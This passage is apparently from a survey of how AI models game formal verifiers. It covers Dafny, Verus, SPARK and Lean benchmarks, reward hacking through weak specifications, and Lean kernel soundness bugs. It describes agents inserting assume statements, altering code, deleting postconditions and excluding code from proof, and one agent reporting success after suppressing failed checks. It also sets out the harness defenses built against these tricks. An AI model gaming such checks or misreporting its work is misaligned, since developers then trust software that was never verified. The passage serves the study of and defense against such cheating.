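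A reader who wants to know whether the Navier–Stokes theorem is true has to compare the final Lean statement and its definitions with the official problem. The mismatched lemmas matter to readers who want to rely on the English proof, and those readers have to check that proof separately.

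## Dafny programs with assumptions, altered code or weak postconditions

A verified program has more parts that can go wrong than a theorem and its proof. A Dafny method combines a contract (its `requires` and `ensures` clauses), executable code, and annotations for the solver, such as loop invariants. In some tasks the model writes only the annotations, while in others it writes the code or even the contract. Dafny checks that the code satisfies the contract, but not whether the model changed parts it was supposed to leave alone or whether the contract describes what the program is meant to do.

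### Assumptions and switched-off checks

In *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected 782 Dafny programs that verify, removed their loop invariants and assertions, and asked language models to put them back. About 27% of the programs still verified without them, and the best model at the time, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68%. An attempt counted as a success only if the model kept every `requires` and `ensures` clause and used neither `assume false` nor the attribute `{:verify false}`.

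The paper illustrates the two bans with a binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. Without loop invariants, Dafny reports that an index may be out of range and that it cannot prove a postcondition. Putting `assume false` on the first line of the body removes both errors, since anything follows from a contradiction. Dafny then reports "3 verified, 0 errors", as it does for an honest solution. With `{:verify false}`, Dafny skips the method's proof.

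These examples illustrate possible outputs, and Loughridge and colleagues don't report how often any model produced one. Both tricks are easy to find with a text search, but models have kept using such tricks in other languages. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a model-written Verus proof that assumes its own postcondition.

### Changing the program

DafnyBench's success rule protects the contract but does not mention the executable code, although the prompts told models not to modify the lines they received. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, give an example of a prompted model doing so. The model had to supply invariants for a loop that moves array elements no larger than p towards the front. Slightly shortened, the loop was:

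```
b := a + 1;
while b < n
{
  if X[b] <= p {
    X[a], X[b] := X[b], X[a];
    a := a + 1;
  }
  b := b + 1;
}
```

The model changed the first line to `b := a` and added the invariant a ≤ b ≤ n.

In the original, a can equal n when the program reaches the loop, which makes b equal to n + 1. The loop then never runs, but Dafny still rejects the invariant because b ≤ n is false on entry. After the model's edit, b starts at n in this case and the invariant holds. Each iteration also preserves it, since b increases by 1 and a by at most 1.

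The correct solution needs two invariants, 0 ≤ a < b ≤ n + 1 and b = n + 1 ⇒ a = n. Finding the second was the hard part of the task, and the edit made it unnecessary. The edit also changes what the program computes. With X = [1, 5], p = 1, a = 0 and n = 2, the original loop ends with a = 0 and the altered loop with a = 1.

A search for banned words would find nothing here, because the altered file contains none. Asking the model for the invariants separately would avoid the problem, but invariants may belong in several nested loops, so earlier systems let the model return the whole file. Banerjee and colleagues keep that arrangement and add a diff-checker. It uses Dafny's own parser to strip the annotations from the returned file, then compares what is left with the original program. If anything differs, it rejects the attempt before running the verifier. In the example, stripping the invariant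 leaves `b := a`, which does not match. (A harness of this kind still needs a rule against `assume` if its stripping step treats assumptions as annotations.)

It is unclear how much altered code has inflated published scores. Banerjee and colleagues say that cheating led to overestimates in earlier work, but they don't report how many attempts their diff-checker rejected. They report that benchmark fixes raised two Claude models' scores by 3.6 and 4.0 points, but those gains came from repairing programs that DafnyBench's script for removing annotations had damaged. The script damaged 70 of the 782 programs, for example by deleting only the first line of a multi-line invariant. These programs did not compile, which lowered scores.

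Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, reran DafnyBench with its original prompts and success rule. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% of the programs, and at least one of the tested models solved 97%. Newer models are much better at this task, but here too, some of the solutions may have altered the code.

### A contract that a trivial body satisfies

The binary search that DafnyBench uses as an illustration also has a weak postcondition. Here is an equivalent contract with a new body:

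```
method Find(nums: array<int>, key: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires Sorted(nums)
  ensures 0 <= pos < nums.Length ==> nums[pos] == key
  ensures pos == -1 ==> key !in nums[..]
{
  return -2;
}
```

The first postcondition requires the key to be at the returned position if that position lies inside the array. The second requires the key to be absent if the returned position is −1. Neither applies to −2, so the method verifies without reading the array.

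Adding `ensures -1 <= pos < nums.Length` repairs the contract. That clause would also be too weak on its own, since a method that always returns −1 satisfies it. Each clause rules out wrong answers that the others allow, so omitting one can make the contract nearly worthless.

An incomplete contract does no harm in DafnyBench, where the code is fixed and the model adds only annotations. It matters when somebody deletes the code and asks a model to write a new method from the contract. Human authors often leave contracts incomplete. Loughridge and colleagues collected 1,112 verified files from GitHub and excluded from the benchmark the 374 that had no `ensures` clause.

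Making Dafny verify a test can expose a weak contract. Like Verus, Dafny verifies a call using only the called method's contract. Suppose a test searches for 5 in an array that contains only 5, and asserts that the answer is 0. Dafny cannot prove this from the contract above, because the contract also permits −2. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) used tests like this on 110 programs for which prompted models wrote the contracts and annotations. Weak postconditions consistently made the tests fail, even where the method bodies had verified. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts, so current models can often write an adequate contract when something checks it. But tests cover only chosen inputs, so a contract that passes them can still be too weak for other inputs.

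### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" for the task of writing code and its proof from a formal specification. Their benchmark is the largest of its kind, with 12,504 specifications. They took many of them from existing collections, including DafnyBench, by deleting the code and proofs. They then tested nine prompted models on the tasks that survived their quality checks:

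| Language | Specifications | Tasks solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The Lean success rate leaves out one large source, FVAPPS, whose specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions.

The harness gives the model a file with marked gaps and inserts the model's text into those gaps, so the model cannot simply rewrite a postcondition as `ensures true`. It also searches the new text for ways around the checker, such as `assume` in Dafny and `sorry` in Lean. The researchers based this search partly on cheating they had seen during their experiments. If the search finds something, the model receives an error message and may try again, usually up to five attempts in total. The final scores therefore don't show how often models tried to cheat. The researchers also worried that a model might open a comment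 in one gap and close it in another, which would comment out the specification in between, but no model did this.

A subtler problem is a specification that contains its own solution. One Dafny task is to count the numbers between a and b that are divisible by k. The file defines a function `CountDivisiblesInRange` that computes the answer, and the postcondition requires the result to equal that function's value. A one-line body that calls the function satisfies this postcondition. The program may well be correct, but it is very little evidence of the model's ability. Marking the function as `ghost` stops executable code from calling it while still allowing its use in the specification. This helps only partly, because a model can copy the definition into its own code.

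Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source to find out what the checks had missed. They found no further cheating, but roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So about a quarter of the successes solved a task other than the intended one.

The sample covers 25 combinations of language and source, so it contains at most 125 outputs. Finding no cheating in so few outputs is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The 9% is also a share of successes, not of all benchmark tasks, and weak specifications are easier to satisfy. If 3% of the Lean tasks had specifications so weak that models always solved them, those tasks would make up 11% of the Lean successes, because models solved only 27% of the Lean tasks.

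One Lean task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification requires that a value be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. A model's solution returned the empty list for every input. This satisfies the specification because no value is in the empty list or occurs in it once, so both sides of the condition are always false. The specification should have required separately that the result contain the same values as the input and that each occur only once. The task file included an example whose expected output would have exposed the mistake, but the example was in a comment, which Lean ignores.

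Models introduced other weaknesses while translating specifications. One Dafny file left some of its functions for splitting and reading input text without definitions. The model that translated the file into Verus filled these in with dummy values and made the test for valid input always return true. The researchers had used a language model to compare translations with their originals, but some bad translations evidently got through.

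They consider these tasks valid, though not the intended ones. This seems fair to the models, which had no English description to compare with the specification. But it makes "82% of Dafny tasks solved" a less reliable measure of correct software.

In 49 of the 62 Lean tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, the supplied part of the file has a further defect, a definition made with `sorry`. If a theorem uses that definition, `#print axioms` will list `sorryAx` even for a correct solution, so a strict axiom check would reject it. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, later tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks, including these 62, always inserting the model's text into the original specification, as before. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% when it was allowed up to 50 calls per task and could search Lean's library. With a score that high, the remaining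 doubts about it mostly concern the specifications.

### Requiring the code and the contract to imply each other

Ordinary verification shows that every result the code returns satisfies the contract. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) also requires the contract to allow only the result that the code returns. Dafny checks both requirements in a combined test called the equivalence score.

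Their example is a method `Max` that returns the larger of a and b, with only the postcondition that the result is at least a. The reverse check looks roughly like this:

```
method CheckMax(a: int, b: int)
{
  var m: int := *;
  assume m >= a;
  var v := Max(a, b);
  assert v == m;
}
```

The star gives m an arbitrary value, and the next line restricts it to values the contract allows. The `assume` is legitimate because it comes from the harness. If a = 1 and b = 2, m could be 1, 2 or 50, so Dafny cannot prove the assertion and the contract fails. The always-empty list and the search that returns −2 would fail in the same way.

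When Zeng and colleagues applied the test to older benchmarks, it accepted 76% of the programs in DafnySynthesis, 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench. Some of the remaining programs have good contracts. The test accepts a contract only if it leaves exactly one possible result for each input, but some good contracts allow several. For example, a search may return any position of a repeated value. The solver may also fail to find a proof that exists. One contract in DafnySynthesis failed because it omitted the fact that swapping two array elements leaves the array's length unchanged. No program could have exploited that omission, because Dafny arrays cannot change length.

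The more important limitation is that the code and the contract can agree and both be wrong. In one problem, the task was to count the valid ways to arrange players in a tournament bracket. The model's program computes 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n players, which is the number of ways the matches in a fixed bracket can turn out, and its contract requires the same value. The program also passed 85% of the unit tests, which a model had written. A model can usually make its code and contract match by restating the code, including any bugs, in the contract.

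Something similar happened when the researchers tested prompted models on newly created problems. GPT-5 had the highest equivalence rate, 2.65% with four attempts per problem, but its matching pairs often solved a simplified version of the problem. The paper calls this hacking the reward, though nobody was training GPT-5 on the score. These were 2025 models, so the low rate is probably a poor guide to how current ones perform.

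Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which one language model translates the contract back into English and another compares the translation with the original request. They report that this stage caught the tournament error, scoring the match 5 out of 100. However, the explanation printed with the score discusses ski resorts and mountain revenues, which appear in neither the request nor the translation. The paper may have printed the wrong explanation, or the judge may have compared the wrong texts. Either way, the example is poor evidence that the second stage works.

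### Training models on Dafny's verdict

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open-source models to write Dafny programs for fixed specifications, with rewards based on compiler and verifier results. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found that the models were exploiting weak postconditions in the specifications instead of writing the intended solutions. Tan calls this "specification hacking".

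He removed the underspecified and vulnerable tasks and trained again, this time letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. The pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because he changed both the tasks and the training method, the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result was hacking. It is still good evidence that reinforcement learning finds weak contracts when they are available. Unlike DeepSeek's false proofs in Lean, the programs that exploited these contracts satisfied their specifications, so a stricter harness would not have helped.

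The incentive is more direct when the model also writes the specification. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write specifications for existing Dafny code. When they rewarded verification, the model exploited the reward by writing weak specifications. They responded with a reward that compares the model's preconditions and postconditions with a reference. To be at least as strong as the reference, a specification must accept every input that the reference accepts and guarantee at least as much about the result. A precondition that excludes nearly every input fails the first requirement, and `ensures true` fails the second unless the reference also guarantees nothing.

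Yan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the reference specifications for their training data and used Dafny to check them, while people only spot-checked the results. A reference produced this way can be weak, and a model then earns the reward by writing a slightly better one. Zeng and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a model from the same project on harder problems, rewarding it for improving on deliberately incomplete contracts. It succeeded on 54% of the validation problems, but almost none of its contracts were complete enough to pass the equivalence test. They suggest this happened because the starting model had learned from problems that were too simple. The reward may also have contributed, since it did not require a complete contract.

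Other developers ban the most obvious shortcuts. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for a specification that contains `assume`, changes the original code, or uses a vacuous clause such as `ensures true` or `requires false` (which no input meets). Without the rule against vacuous clauses, an empty contract that verifies could score higher than a serious attempt that fails. That rule does not cover a clause like `r >= 0`, which is meaningful but too weak, so *SpecRL* also uses tests to reward more complete specifications. The more recent *AuXSpec* (2026) gives partial rewards for passing successive stages and also needed extra rules, each to block a shortcut that the stages would otherwise have rewarded.

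## Verus and SPARK agents that assume what they should prove

Verus checks Rust programs much as Dafny checks Dafny programs, but developers use it for operating systems, storage systems and other software that depends on a lot of unverified code. Verus therefore needs several ways to accept a fact without proof, and models have used these to get past the verifier.

### Why Verus has escape hatches

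| Escape hatch | What Verus accepts without proof |
|---|---|
| `assume(P)` | The fact P, from that line on |
| `admit()` | The current goal |
| `external_body` | A function's postcondition, whatever its body does |
| `axiom` | A whole lemma |

Part of any real system lies outside the verified code. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) gives hardware, libraries and the environment as examples. A verified storage system, for instance, relies on the disk to keep what the driver sends it. With `external_body`, a programmer can state this assumption as a contract for the rest of the program to use.

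Programmers also use `assume` as a placeholder, much as Lean users use `sorry`. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) found 17 functions in Atmosphere, a verified operating system, for which developers had written much of the proof but left in one or two assumptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of the proofs.

Verus reports success even when such assumptions remain. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) worked with Claude to verify a doubly linked list, a chain of items that each point to the next and the previous one, and reduced the number of `assume` statements from 75 to 11. Verus's final report was "45 verified, 0 errors", with the 11 assumptions still in the file.

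They then wrote a set of reusable instructions and gave it to several agents, which had to verify lists that stored their items in different ways:

| List | Agent | `assume` | Axioms | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array-based | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 | 10 |
| Array-based | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 | 20 |
| Array-based | Claude 4.8 Max, two runs | 0 | 0 | 40 and 50 |
| Rust's standard list | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 10 |
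| SlotMap | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 10 |

Counting only `assume` statements would make the last two proofs look complete. The instructions allow axioms where Verus cannot reason about the underlying library, so these agents were not cheating. But a harness that checks only Verus's error count cannot distinguish any of these results from a full proof.

### A function that assumes its own postcondition

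Unproved assumptions do more damage when accepted programs become training data. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, from February 2026, describes VeruSyn, a pipeline in which a fine-tuned Llama model writes Rust programs with specifications and proofs. Programs that pass become training data for the next version of the generator and finally for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Although the pipeline uses supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, the models are still trained to imitate any cheat that passes.

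One generated function should return true exactly when every number in a list is below a threshold t. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```
fn below_threshold(l: &[i32], t: i32) -> (result: bool)
  ensures
    result == forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t,
{
  for i in 0..l.len() {
    if l[i] >= t { return false; }
  }
  assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t);
  true
}
```

The code is correct, but it lacks a loop invariant stating that all the numbers checked so far are below t. Instead, the `assume` line supplies the conclusion, copied from the postcondition. Verus would also accept the function without the loop, even though the function would then return true for every list.

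The most common cheat was to change the specification. In one case the model deleted the keyword `ensures`, so the postconditions joined the list of preconditions above them. The function then had no postconditions, and its callers had to establish the facts it was supposed to prove. Another output had an endless loop just before the return value. Verus accepted any claim about what happened after that loop, because the program would never reach that point.

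VeruSyn's first filter compares specifications. A parser turns each program into a syntax tree, and the filter computes a hash (a short fingerprint) for every part of the tree. A single symbol's hash depends on its text, and a larger expression's hash depends on its type and the hashes of its parts. So changing one symbol changes the hash of the whole specification, but changing the spacing does not. The filter looks up each original function by name and rejects the output if the function is missing or its specification has a different hash.

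The hash depends on syntax, so the filter would also reject a harmless change from x > 0 to 0 < x. More seriously, VeruSyn's generator often writes the specification itself, first producing a program with a specification and then a second version with a proof. In those cases, the filter can establish only that the two versions agree.

The second filter searches the input and output for assumption keywords and rejects any output that adds more. Its list includes `assert(false)`, perhaps a slip for `assume(false)`. But `assert(false)` still needs a proof, and it is an ordinary last step in a proof by contradiction, so a filter that rejects it will reject some valid proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it legitimately in a proof that Yang and colleagues print.

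Neither filter covers the endless loop, which is executable code and contains no assumption. Verus's developers addressed it by requiring every loop to have a `decreases` clause, which names a quantity that shrinks on each pass and cannot shrink forever.

VeruSyn generated 43.2 million programs, of which 14.7 million remained after it removed duplicates. Of these, 7.7 million passed, some after a round of debugging. The failures include honest but incomplete proofs as well as cheats, so these numbers do not give a cheating rate. The paper warns that without the filters the model would cheat more and more, though the best evidence for this comes from an earlier system.

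### AlphaVerus without its filters

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs from DafnyBench into Verus. Accepted translations went into a pool of examples, and later prompts included a random selection from it. The model's weights never changed, but the process had a feedback loop similar to the one in training.

As an experiment, the researchers turned off the filters and ran the loop on 100 programs. At first the model used `assume(false)` in one translation. Verus accepted it, the translation became an example, and the model was soon using the statement in every program. The number of correct translations leveled off. When the researchers blocked the statement, the model found other shortcuts, including trivial specifications and a rare debugging option that permits endless loops.

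The full system has three filters:

- String rules reject `assume(false)`, a tag that excludes code from verification, and trivial preconditions.
- A prompted model compares each translation with the Dafny original several times, and enough negative verdicts lead to rejection.
- An "exploit model" receives only the specification and tries to satisfy it with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts the trivial program, AlphaVerus discards the translation.

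The exploit model is the most interesting of these because it can find weak specifications without knowing what the author intended. It would have had a good chance of catching the Dafny search contract that a method can satisfy by returning −2. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a specification can rule out the most obvious trivial programs and still be incomplete. AlphaVerus ended up with 247 accepted translations and 579 successful exploits. Several exploits may target the same specification, but weak specifications were evidently common.

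The experiment used a 2024 model that had seen very little Verus code, so it is weak evidence of how often current models would start to cheat. It is much stronger evidence of how one accepted cheat can spread when a model imitates examples, even without a reward.

### How often prompted agents cheated

The Verus guide warns that language models will sometimes "cheat" if nothing prevents it, particularly on hard tasks. The typical methods it lists are using the four escape hatches above, changing specifications, and changing the executable code to make it easier to verify.

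Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They prompted existing models without further training. Their benchmark, VeruSAGE-Bench, has 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems. The files average 947 lines, compared with 32 in an earlier Verus benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, proving 81% of the tasks when it ran in GitHub's command-line coding agent with a fairly simple prompt.

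Most of that prompt consists of rules against the methods in the guide's list. It also tells the agent to run a cheat checker before finishing and to fix any illegal changes. The checker uses static analysis, which means that it examines the code without running it. The share of tasks on which each model cheated was:

| Model | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | Below 1.5% |
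| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | Below 1.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | Below 1.5% |

The cheating rate fell from 14% to 1.5% of 849 tasks, a large drop from about 120 tasks to about 13. The checker may not account for all of it. In a related test, the researchers removed both the checker and Verus's standard library, and all three models solved fewer tasks. If the cheating rates come from the same runs, the library may explain some of the difference, because a model that can find a useful lemma has less need to cheat. If the checker produced the percentages, they also leave out any cheats it cannot recognize.

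GPT-5 gave up much sooner than the Claude models in this set-up, which left it less opportunity to cheat, so its low rate doesn't necessarily mean it is more honest. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Yang and colleagues explain the remaining cases as partial proofs. When a model could not finish, it tended to mark the gap with `assume`, `admit` or an axiom, as a human developer might. A harness has to reject any such file, but whether the agent was being deceptive depends on what it told the user about the gap.

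Changing a specification can also be the right thing to do. In unfinished parts of Atmosphere, Sonnet 4.5 proposed changes to five lemmas, and the human experts confirmed all five. One lemma stated that after removing the first element of a non-empty sequence, the rest does not contain that value. This is false for [1, 1]. The model found the counterexample after several failed proofs and added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates. The same edit would count as cheating on a benchmark because it makes the task easier, but here it corrected a mistake and the developers could review it.

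### Comparing escape hatches with the original task

A harness that banned words such as `external_body` would reject correct solutions on VeruSAGE-Bench. To fit each task into a single file, Yang and colleagues removed the bodies of the other functions that the task depends on and tagged those functions `external_body`, so the tag also appears in correct solutions.

Strelbytska and colleagues solve this problem by comparing each solution with its task. In TLA-Verus (October 2026), they translate specifications from TLA+, a language engineers use to model distributed systems, into Verus and ask prompted models to prove properties of the specifications. They apply two checks.

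The first uses lynette, a comparison tool from an earlier Verus project. Like DafnyPro's diff-checker, lynette ignores proof annotations and requires the rest of the original task to stay the same, including the definitions that the contracts use. A solution may add lemmas and definitions but not delete anything. Lynette would have caught the deleted `ensures` and the added endless loop in VeruSyn's examples. But it deliberately doesn't check what proofs contain, so a model could still write `admit()` in one.

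The second check covers that gap by rejecting any escape hatch that appears in the solution but not in the task, so only the task writer decides which facts to trust. It ignores comments, so a model can mention `assume` in an explanation without penalty. It also catches some disguises, such as importing `admit` under another name or hiding `assume(false)` inside a macro. The paper lists these as patterns the check detects but does not report how often models tried them.

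If a task already contains one `assume`, a tool that only checks for new kinds of escape hatch would allow a second. Counting occurrences would prevent this, but a model could still replace the condition inside the existing `assume` with `false`. To prevent that too, the tool has to compare what each escape hatch asserts. Even this comparison doesn't help if an axiom in the original task is itself false, as Graph2Tac's use of `skip_axiom` in Coq showed.

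Strelbytska and colleagues restricted the output further when they tested eleven models. For each task, the model returned only the body of one proof, which the harness inserted into the original file, much as in the vericoding benchmark. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro each solved all 40 tasks, so these restrictions do not seem to hinder a strong prover.

A solution can satisfy both checks and still prove nothing useful. In one case the property was that a cluster of computers never has two leaders in the same election term. The agent first declared this false and gave a ten-step counterexample. A second agent, acting as reviewer, found that the specification did not allow its first step, and the original agent then proved the property. But the property held only because the specification mistakenly required the set of messages to have two different values at once. So no computer could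 ever become a candidate, and there were never two leaders. The proof was valid, but it provides no assurance about a working election system.

### SPARK agents that silenced failed checks

SPARK is a subset of the Ada programming language for software that needs high reliability. Its verifier, GNATprove, generates logical formulas and passes them to SMT solvers, much as Dafny and Verus do. SPARK also lets programmers bypass proof. `pragma Assume` makes GNATprove accept a fact without proof, `SPARK_Mode => Off` excludes code from verification, and `pragma Annotate` can mark a failed check as justified.

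In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used prompted agents to write and verify cryptographic and network software, first with GPT-5.5 and later with Claude Opus 4.8. GNATprove eventually proved 49,280 formulas for the collection. In the first attempt at ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that is designed to resist quantum computers, the agent suppressed the formulas it could not prove with `pragma Assume` and reported success.

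A human reviewer noticed this use of `pragma Assume`, and the agent's instructions now forbid it. The agent stopped doing it but began to exclude code from verification with `SPARK_Mode => Off` in many places, which also kept the difficult code away from the prover.

Philipp relies on written instructions and human review to prevent this. Some code, such as network connection code, has to stay outside SPARK, so an automatic ban on `SPARK_Mode => Off` would reject legitimate programs. The comparison used in TLA-Verus would not fully solve the problem either, because Philipp's agents wrote whole programs from scratch and there was no original file to show which exclusions were acceptable. A tool could still list every exclusion for a person to approve one by one, which seems safer than relying on a reviewer to notice them all.

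The false report of success makes this stronger evidence of bad behavior than an `assume` left in an unfinished proof. But it is a single incident from an experience report, which gives no count of how often such things happened. The agent may also have defined success as a clean result from GNATprove.

AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes a similar case, also with a prompted agent. AdaCore, which develops SPARK tools, asked the agent to translate part of a drone-control research platform from C++ into SPARK and prove that it had no run-time errors. The agent proved very little and filled the code with `pragma Annotate` statements justifying the failed checks. Some of the code later turned out to be unprovable because the agent had copied bugs from the C++ version, which accepting the justifications could have hidden. One of these bugs could give a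 sensor's field of view a negative width.

The same project also needed a legitimate axiom. SPARK bounds a sine between −1 and 1, but one calculation required a narrower range for a limited set of angles. AdaCore's engineer stated that range as an axiom and explained the reasoning in a comment. The agent later proposed a similar, correct axiom. An automated search for unproved facts can't easily distinguish legitimate axioms from illegitimate ones, so somebody has to read the justification.

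Even when an agent leaves no improper assumptions, the specification may omit something important. For most of Philipp's network software, GNATprove proved only that there were no run-time errors such as overflows. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections, the agent swapped two inputs in the formula for deriving encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order of the inputs. The initial exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, also appeared to work because it did not use the derived keys. The mistake became apparent when OpenSSH and the new code could not exchange the first encrypted packet.

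## Faults in the Lean kernel and in the auditing tools

In every Lean case described so far, the kernel either checked the proof correctly by its own rules or never received it. In the summer of 2026, however, people produced several false proofs that the kernel accepted. A fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement is called a soundness bug. Soundness bugs in the kernel are especially serious because the usual checks for errors, extra axioms and altered statements depend on the kernel's verdict being right.

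### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing has never produced a counterexample.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, with no `sorry` in it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False on 28 July and reported it as issue 14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report and released a patched version the same day.

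The fault was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number followed by another list. An inductive type is nested if its definition uses the type inside another one, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to replace "list of trees". But some types have a phantom parameter, an argument that none of their parts mentions. The auxiliary type omitted phantom parameters, so the kernel never checked them. An expression that broke the typing rules could be passed as a phantom parameter and used to prove False.

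The fix makes the kernel check those arguments. De Moura stresses that the bug was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean's front end already checked the same arguments, so writing the definition in ordinary Lean source would have caused an error. The disproof used metaprogramming, code that runs while Lean processes a file, to send the definition straight to the kernel.

Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

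### Who found the fault, and why

The release note for the fix, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), credits Kumar with discovering the bug and Gopinathan with reporting it. Kumar seems to have published the false proof deliberately. One Lean user commented that he used it cheekily in the launch of his company, which relies on Candle, a formally verified proof checker that he co-wrote.

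Kumar may have asked the model to find a kernel bug, in which case it did what he wanted. If he asked it to settle the Collatz conjecture and it exploited the kernel instead, this would be a striking case of a prompted agent cheating. De Moura does not name the model or describe its instructions, so the case is not good evidence for either possibility.

The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the phantom parameters, but the version used had a different bug. When a proof term extracted one component of a structure, such as the first half of a pair, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. The disproof placed an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the phantom parameters, which Lean's own kernel did not check.

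Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available. This is plausible, since people found many more such bugs over the following weeks.

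### Whether existing mathematics was affected

The postmortem identifies no established theorem that depended on the bug. A mathematician writing ordinary Lean could hardly have relied on it by accident, because the front end would have rejected the bad definition.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof that anything it accepts is consistent if the underlying set theory is. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. A bug in the compiler or runtime behind con-leche could still cause a wrong verdict, but it is now very unlikely that a kernel bug has let a contradiction into Mathlib. It is harder to be as confident about the largest AI-written projects, one of which has over 50 million lines. De Moura says the current method for running external kernels does not scale to projects of that size.

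### Paulson's criticism

Citing the Collatz case, Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that storing complete proof terms for independent programs to check is a heavy burden for little benefit. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case nanoda had missed the error too. He prefers an older design in which the programming language allows only the rules of inference to create theorems, so the system does not have to store proofs. He also thinks systems such as Lean put too much into their kernels.

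Part of Paulson's argument was out of date two days after he posted it, when de Moura reported that an AI system specializing in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them. Paulson's complaint about the kernel's size holds up better. Nested inductive types are complicated, and another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug in handling them because its code for inductive types was ported from Lean's kernel. Lean4lean's developers are formally verifying it, but their consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types.

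### Other kernel faults found with AI

In January 2026, before this series of discoveries, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) showed that a malformed definition could get a false proof past both SafeVerify and lean4checker. The replay skipped definitions marked as unsafe, and the later check missed them. Within six hours, SafeVerify's developer had changed the tool to look for these definitions before replaying a submission. Lean's own tool, comparator, had already rejected the proof. Hanson built the example by hand to test the tools.

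AI played a larger part that summer. Three days before the Collatz disproof appeared, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious metaprogram could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator, but the Collatz bug could defeat it unless the user also ran an up-to-date external kernel.

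Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes. Two fixed soundness bugs that could defeat comparator, including the Collatz bug. Four fixed bugs that could not defeat it, of which three were soundness bugs and the fourth possibly was. The other six were precautions or repairs with no known effect on soundness.

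The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) followed eleven days later with more soundness fixes. One bug concerned the way the kernel decides whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its procedure is cautious and sometimes fails to recognize a true equality. To save time, the kernel remembered successful comparisons and grouped the expressions together. This caused a problem in the following situation:

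1. The kernel compares A with C directly and fails to recognize that they are equal.
2. It later establishes that A equals B and that B equals C, so all three go into one group.
3. When it compares A with C again, it finds them in the same group and answers yes.

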